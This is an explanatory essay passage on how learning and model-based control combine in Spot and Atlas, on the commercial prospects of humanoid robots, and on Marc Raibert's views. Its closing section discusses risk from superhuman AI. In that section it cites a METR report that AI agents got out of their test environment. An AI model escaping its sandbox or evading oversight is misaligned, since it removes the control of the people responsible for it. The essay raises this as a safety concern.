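In February 2025 Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute agreed to use reinforcement learning on the electric Atlas. Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* (2025) names the transfer from simulation to hardware as one of the hardest problems. The partners also wanted Atlas to use its whole body to move heavy objects. One team had previously needed six weeks for three steps, and Raibert said the work would help by "streamlining the process to achieve new skills".

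Researchers at the two organisations have since trained humanoid robots to imitate movements from motion capture, ordinary video and animation. Imitation makes the reward easier to write, because much of it can measure how closely the robot follows the example. The robot must still learn to keep its balance, since an animated character can move in ways that physics doesn't allow.

Atlas learned to handle objects by a different method. In August 2025 Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics announced a "large behavior model" for the robot, a neural network that learns from human demonstrations. Russ Tedrake, who argues that robots need less robot data than people think, led the Toyota institute's side. According to Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled Atlas's hands, torso and feet while the company's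 model predictive control kept the robot balanced and kept it from hitting itself. The network learned to produce similar commands from camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. It predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and the robot usually carries out half of that before the network predicts again.

In the main demonstration, Atlas folded Spot legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a bin for other parts, and emptied a second bin into a cart. Early versions couldn't recover if a part fell on the floor or a lid closed. The team added demonstrations of recovery and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. Boston Dynamics concludes that programming a new manipulation skill no longer takes an advanced degree and years of experience. This largely answers Raibert's complaint about skilled programmers, but somebody still has to demonstrate the skill.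 The company gives no success rates for these tasks.

The network uses the same control interface as the human operator, so model predictive control still helps produce the robot's movements. The network learns the sequence of actions, which would be very hard to write as a cost function, while model-based control handles the body, whose physics the engineers know well.

### What the combinations look like

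Boston Dynamics combined the two methods in Spot's product software at about the time of Raibert's prediction. A learned policy took over the part of the walking strategy that was hardest to program, and Spot no longer had to run dozens of model predictive controllers side by side. Before releasing it, the company tested it on robots that together walked for more than 2,000 hours a week. Engineers recreated the robots' falls in simulation where they could, then used them to train or test the next policy. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot became less likely to fall, even on very slippery ground, but it also says that the limitations of the controller's model still largely apply to the whole system.

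The RAI Institute reversed this arrangement when it taught Spot to move car tyres. The institute's *From Walking to Working* (2025) shows the robot stacking a 15-kilogram tyre, although its arm can lift only 11 kilograms. A learned policy keeps Spot balanced and lets it walk on three legs while the fourth helps with the tyre. A planner above the policy determines what the body and arm should do.

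Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Sumo*, developed this method further. Their planner is a form of model predictive control that works by guessing. Twenty times a second it makes 32 variations of its current plan and simulates each one for 1.5 seconds, with the learned policy moving the simulated legs. It uses the best three to improve the plan, and the robot carries out the beginning of the result. In the simulated tests, the cost for moving any object to a goal was

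J = 60 × (distance from object to goal) + 4 × (distance from gripper to object) + 20 × (speed of object)

so the planner favoured plans that brought the gripper to the object and left the object at rest on the goal. To make Spot stand an object upright instead, the researchers replaced this cost with one based on tilt and didn't retrain anything.

With the policy, the planner usually needs to choose only nine numbers, three for the movement of the body and six for the arm. Otherwise it would have to try random commands for all 19 joints, most of which would make a legged robot fall over. The planner, in turn, means that a policy doesn't have to learn every new task in advance.

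Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches in simulation on a box, a chair, a traffic cone, a tyre and a tyre rack. The combination succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with every object, while planning alone never exceeded 50 percent. Reinforcement learning alone was competitive on the first three objects but did much worse on the tyre and the tyre rack. It also needed 15 reward terms, compared with three cost terms for the combination.

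This comparison somewhat favours the combination. The researchers tuned the learned policy's reward on the box and reused it for the other objects, whereas the planner received an accurate model of each object's shape. The result shows how useful such a model is when one is available, but not that reinforcement learning couldn't learn to handle a tyre with more work. The RAI Institute used learning at both levels to make Spot roll a tyre along the floor, because friction and contact were too hard to model accurately. Training took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

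The combination succeeded on the physical robot in 72 of 80 attempts at eight tasks, including dragging a crowd barrier larger than Spot. These tasks needed more terms in the cost function than the simulated ones did, to prevent falls and check the robot's grip.

*Rambo* (2025) divides the work differently. A physical model calculates the main torques for a four-legged robot, and a learned policy adds corrections to make up for the model's errors. The model gives the robot precise control over how hard it pushes, which learned policies often lack. The robot could push a shopping cart, balance a plate and hold soft objects.

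Raibert was therefore right that the two methods would combine, though he didn't say how, and engineers haven't settled on one arrangement. Learning works well when a robot must repeat a skill, such as walking, in conditions that are hard to describe. Planning is useful when the task keeps changing but someone can supply a model of the object and a measure of success. The running Spot and the jumping bicycle show that learned policies can produce outstanding athletic performances without a planner choosing each movement, though these policies still depend on physical models during training.

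The tyre-moving Spot still has little of the perception that Raibert includes in athletic intelligence. It relies on cameras around the room to locate itself and the tyre, and a separate desktop computer does the planning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a vision-language-action model could one day supply the goals, object models or costs that people now provide.

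## General-purpose and humanoid robots

The robots that learned to run, jump and lift in those experiments include a quadruped, a bicycle and a humanoid. Raibert was slow to warm to humanoids. Early in his career he believed that only mobility, dexterity, perception and intelligence mattered in a robot. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2024 that his ideal then was a machine that looked like "a pile of junk" until it moved, and then seemed to have some kind of life. He now thinks a robot's looks add to the effect of its movement, but he still puts what it can do first.

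### Whether a robot needs human form

Humanoids put Raibert off at first because part of their appeal was cosmetic. Once Boston Dynamics was building them, he noticed that they had a special effect on people, including other engineers, even though most humanoids don't look much like a person. Spot is popular with audiences too. When Raibert takes one to a talk, people want to pet it, dress it up and pose for selfies with it.

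A robot's appearance can also affect where it can work. Spot's size came from a meeting with Larry Page of Google, which had bought Boston Dynamics. Page asked for a robot of about 60 pounds that wouldn't intimidate people in a house the way BigDog would have.

Raibert's later remarks on humanoids vary with the occasion. In August 2024 he joined a panel at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. TMTPOST's *Founder of Boston Dynamics Sees Humanoid Robots Not a Practical Tool* paraphrases him as saying that industrial robots were commercially viable, while humanoids were to some extent more of a showcase than a productivity tool. Chiang and Ke's *Boston Dynamics founder charts the future of humanoid robotics* reports that at a forum in South Korea in 2025 he traced humanoids' path from laboratory experiments to emerging commercial systems. *Dynamic robots that learn*, Web Summit's AI-written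 summary of a Vancouver talk that it dates to 2026, says he suggested broadening "humanoid" to cover human intelligence, ambition and morality as well as physical form.

That definition suits someone who thinks robots mainly lack cognition, but it won't help a factory manager choose between legs and wheels. *Trends in Robotics*, from his old company Boston Dynamics, offers a more practical argument, attributing the interest in humanoids to the fact that people are generalists who learn quickly and switch easily between tasks. Stairs, door handles and hand tools already suit the human body, so a robot of roughly that shape could do many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

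The argument supports giving a robot human reach and something like human hands more than it supports copying the human body faithfully. Even Atlas has joints that rotate all the way round. The argument also depends on the robot being able to do many jobs, because a humanoid is an expensive way to do only one. No model in the RoboColosseum tests completed any of the five humanoid tasks.

Specialised machines can be useful without that kind of generality. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes in warehouses, had moved 18 million boxes by November 2025, according to Web Summit's *Redefining robotics with Boston Dynamics*. Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future* reports that the logistics company DHL has signed up for more than 1,000 additional Stretches.

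### Customers, reliability and the home

Raibert told Fridman in 2024 that finding realistic uses that make money was "a big challenge". He said warehouse work was probably the only thing in robotics that made money, apart from the fixed arms that factories have used for decades.

Raibert had learned in the late 1990s that a good machine can fail because nobody will buy it. Boston Dynamics built a simulator that let surgeons practise stitching blood vessels and feel the virtual tissue through their instruments. At a trade show, the company posted surgeons' scores, as in a video game, and they kept coming back to beat each other. But the company expected surgeons to pay for the training, while the surgeons thought the company should pay them for their advice. With 12 or 15 employees, it had no way to sell to hospitals instead, and it dropped the project.

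A paying customer also needs a robot that works every day. Many of the 1,500 or so Spots in the field were in daily use by the time of the interview, and Raibert said it had taken a huge effort to improve "the tail of the reliability curve", meaning the rare failures that remain after engineers have fixed the common ones.

Recent figures from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries show why rare failures matter. Two Spot robots at its Singapore plant have travelled about 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, and 99 percent of their missions have succeeded, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). At that rate, a robot running three missions a day would fail about once a month, and a thousand such robots would fail about 30 times a day. A plant can usually repeat a missed inspection, but a dropped part could stop an assembly line.

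Raibert doesn't consider a solution good enough if it fails as soon as its surroundings change. That is why engineers in Boston Dynamics' videos push a door shut while Spot is opening it, or pull on a rope while it climbs the stairs. Daniela Rus, an MIT roboticist, makes a similar point about humanoids in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, saying that getting a robot to do something once for a video isn't so difficult, but getting it to do a task reliably is much harder.

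Raibert found homes a bigger challenge than BigDog's forest trail, because in the woods a robot can take any path up the hill and there is little to damage, whereas in a house it mustn't even scuff the walls. A home robot must perform well, be safe and be affordable, and these requirements conflict. Motors strong enough to lift a full laundry basket can hurt a child, while weaker motors make the robot safer but less useful. Better sensors may solve this trade-off but make the robot too expensive. Raibert recalled a year in which about three companies making such robots went out of business.

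Raibert said in October 2024 that robots would not be in homes "anytime soon", Kirsner reports. He expected them first in warehouses and factories, which are well organised and can train everybody who comes near the machines. At the Vancouver talk he said robots would take three to five years to become further established in such places. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, was more hopeful about homes. He said in November 2025 that robots might arrive there in five to ten years (Davies and Kroet, 2025, *Robots could reach our homes within 10 years, says Boston Dynamics CEO*).

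### Cheaper robots and useful rivals

In 2024, Raibert thought Spot was still expensive but didn't have to be. He expected Hyundai's experience of making cars to help make robots cheaper and more reliable. Asked how cheap legged robots could become, he said there was "a huge way to go" and that prices hadn't reached their lowest point yet.

*Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) cites experts who think each Atlas robot costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that this could drop to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. Starting from a total of, say, 50 robots, reaching 50,000 would take about ten doublings, so the cost would have to fall by about 14 percent with each one. That seems possible for a machine that few people have yet tried to make cheaply. But the company would have to sell or use tens of thousands of robots while they are still expensive, and customers also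 have to pay for training, repairs and supervision.

Raibert welcomes competitors because when several companies sell quadrupeds, customers stop asking whether a quadruped can do the job and start asking which one to buy. He expected the same to happen with humanoids, which 10 or 12 companies were then developing. The effect presumably depends on the competitors' robots working, since a customer who has had a bad year with one humanoid may not want to try another.

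Investors have been more optimistic than at least one manufacturer. Shares in the Chinese robot maker Unitree rose 460 percent after it went public in August 2026. The same week, its chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said the industry's "ChatGPT moment" was two or three years away at the earliest and five or even ten at the latest (Fortune, 2026).

Raibert's comments on particular competitors are brief and date from February 2024. He admired Elon Musk for what he had done at Tesla and SpaceX and "wouldn't count him out for anything", but didn't think Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, had reached the level of Atlas. He hoped Atlas had helped inspire Musk. He had visited two other humanoid companies, Figure and Apptronik, and thought both had good teams and were doing well. Raibert was still on Boston Dynamics' board at the time, and the Atlas he had in mind was a hydraulic research machine, so his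 remarks are of little use for comparing the companies' present robots.

### Stepping stones to moonshots

Raibert uses theiphrase "stepping stones to moonshots" for his rule of getting a tangible result at least once a year while working toward a distant goal. The rule was in his original proposal for the RAI Institute. Even solving a simplified problem shows the team where it stands, and it keeps people motivated because it usually brings some success.

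His hopping machines had developed in this way, with each version leaving out a difficulty that the team put back later. The first version floated on a tilted air table, which gave it about six feet of travel. The next ran around the room on an apparatus that stopped it from falling sideways. The third hopped freely, which Raibert remembers as "really the scary part", although it turned out not to be that hard.

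The simplified problem may leave out what makes the real one hard. Balance in two dimensions happened to carry over to three, but the team couldn't be sure of that beforehand. Progress in cognition is also harder to see. Anyone can tell whether a robot has landed a somersault, but a robot that understands a job may look just like one that follows a script. Raibert admitted that he hadn't worked out how to show cognitive skills on YouTube. Viewers had already criticised the BigDog videos because a person was steering the robot, though the company had wanted to show only how well its legs worked.

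### Atlas in late 2026

Hyundai also plans to move Atlas from easier work to harder work. The robot is to start by putting car parts in the order workers will need them, and later move on to assembling parts. It is still in training.

Boston Dynamics presented the production model of Atlas in January 2026. The robot can reach up to 2.3 metres, lift 50 kilograms briefly or 30 kilograms continuously, and change its own battery after about four hours, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that a training centre at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia began pilot operations in June and full operations on 22 September. The centre imitates a production site, and trainers teach the robots the work by controlling them remotely.

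Hyundai became the sole owner of Boston Dynamics in July, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, had reported that all the Atlas robots built in the near term would go to Hyundai. Playter resigned early in the year, and on 7 October Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI and its Alexa assistant, took over as chief executive. Prasad's background is mainly in AI rather than robotics, so his appointment fits Raibert's view that cognition is the main barrier, as does Boston Dynamics' partnership with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models on Atlas.

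Hyundai plans to start using Atlas to sort parts in 2028 and to assemble them from 2030. It wants about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years, and a US factory that can make 30,000 a year, or 2,500 a month. Pearl cites a May 2026 report that Boston Dynamics was making four a month.

Some descriptions make Atlas sound further along than it is. Boston Dynamics writes that in early 2026 the robot "left the dance floor for the factory floor", but describes its first industrial deployments as "slated". In November, The Korea Daily ran a headline about Atlas being deployed to a semiconductor factory, but the tests at GlobalFoundries will not begin until early 2027, and are partly meant to find out which tasks the robot could do there.

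There is less evidence that humanoids are commercially useful than there is for Spot and Stretch. Robotics Press' *AW 2026 features Korea humanoid debuts as industry seeks digital transformation*, a weak source, reports combined 2025 revenue of $130 million for those two products and none for Atlas. It also mentions a competitor's robot at a Toyota factory in Canada following a year-long pilot. A customer that continues after a pilot presumably sees some value in the robot, but that doesn't show how much work it does or what the work costs. James Wells, who runs the humanoid company Sanctuary AI, said in May 2026 that humanoids still lacked the performance to be widely useful and were three to seven years from being viable, according to Web Summit's *Humanoid vs purpose-built*.

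Raibert described humanoids as more of a showcase, and that still fits Atlas fairly well. An Atlas robot waved to the crowd at a World Cup match in July 2026, but Atlas is not due to start sorting parts for Hyundai until about two years after that.

The plans also face opposition from workers, which Raibert's list of conditions leaves out. People may not want to work beside a robot even if it is cheap, safe and reliable. Hyundai workers have gone on strike over the robots, and Kia's union has demanded a dedicated body to protect workers' rights. A Hyundai vice-chairman replied that people will still have to operate, train and maintain the machines. Raibert acknowledged to TIME in 2023 that robots could take jobs, but this didn't deter him.

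### Machines smarter than people

Fridman also asked whether machines would reach human or superhuman intelligence. Raibert said that computers were already smarter than people at some things and not even close at others. He asked whether Fridman felt threatened by people smarter than himself. Fridman said no, and Raibert wondered why smarter computers should be a threat, since they could remain "under our control", as computers generally are. Fridman objected that a machine 10 or 100 times smarter might unintentionally have different values from ours. It might do harm while doing a task, he said, and people might be unable to stop it, or even notice, until it was too late. Raibert thought this possible but not worth worrying about. He said that cars kill about 1.25 million people a year yet are a boon, and that engineers can solve the problems they cause. He had told TIME that nobody would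 refuse to teach a one-year-old because of the horrible things the child might one day do.

Raibert is right that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, but his replies don't answer Fridman's objection. Fridman was worried about losing control, and Raibert's first answer assumes that people will keep it. He needs to justify that assumption, because the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had got out of their test environment. His comparison with cars doesn't justify it. Car crashes happen one at a time and in plain view, so engineers can learn from them, and Raibert's own habit of building a robot, breaking it and fixing it works for the same reason. Fridman was describing a failure that people might discover too late to fix. Raibert also compares AI to a toddler, but parents spend years teaching a child how to treat others before it is strong enough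 to do much damage. That comparison is a good reason to keep developing AI only if its developers can teach it how to treat people before it becomes that powerful.
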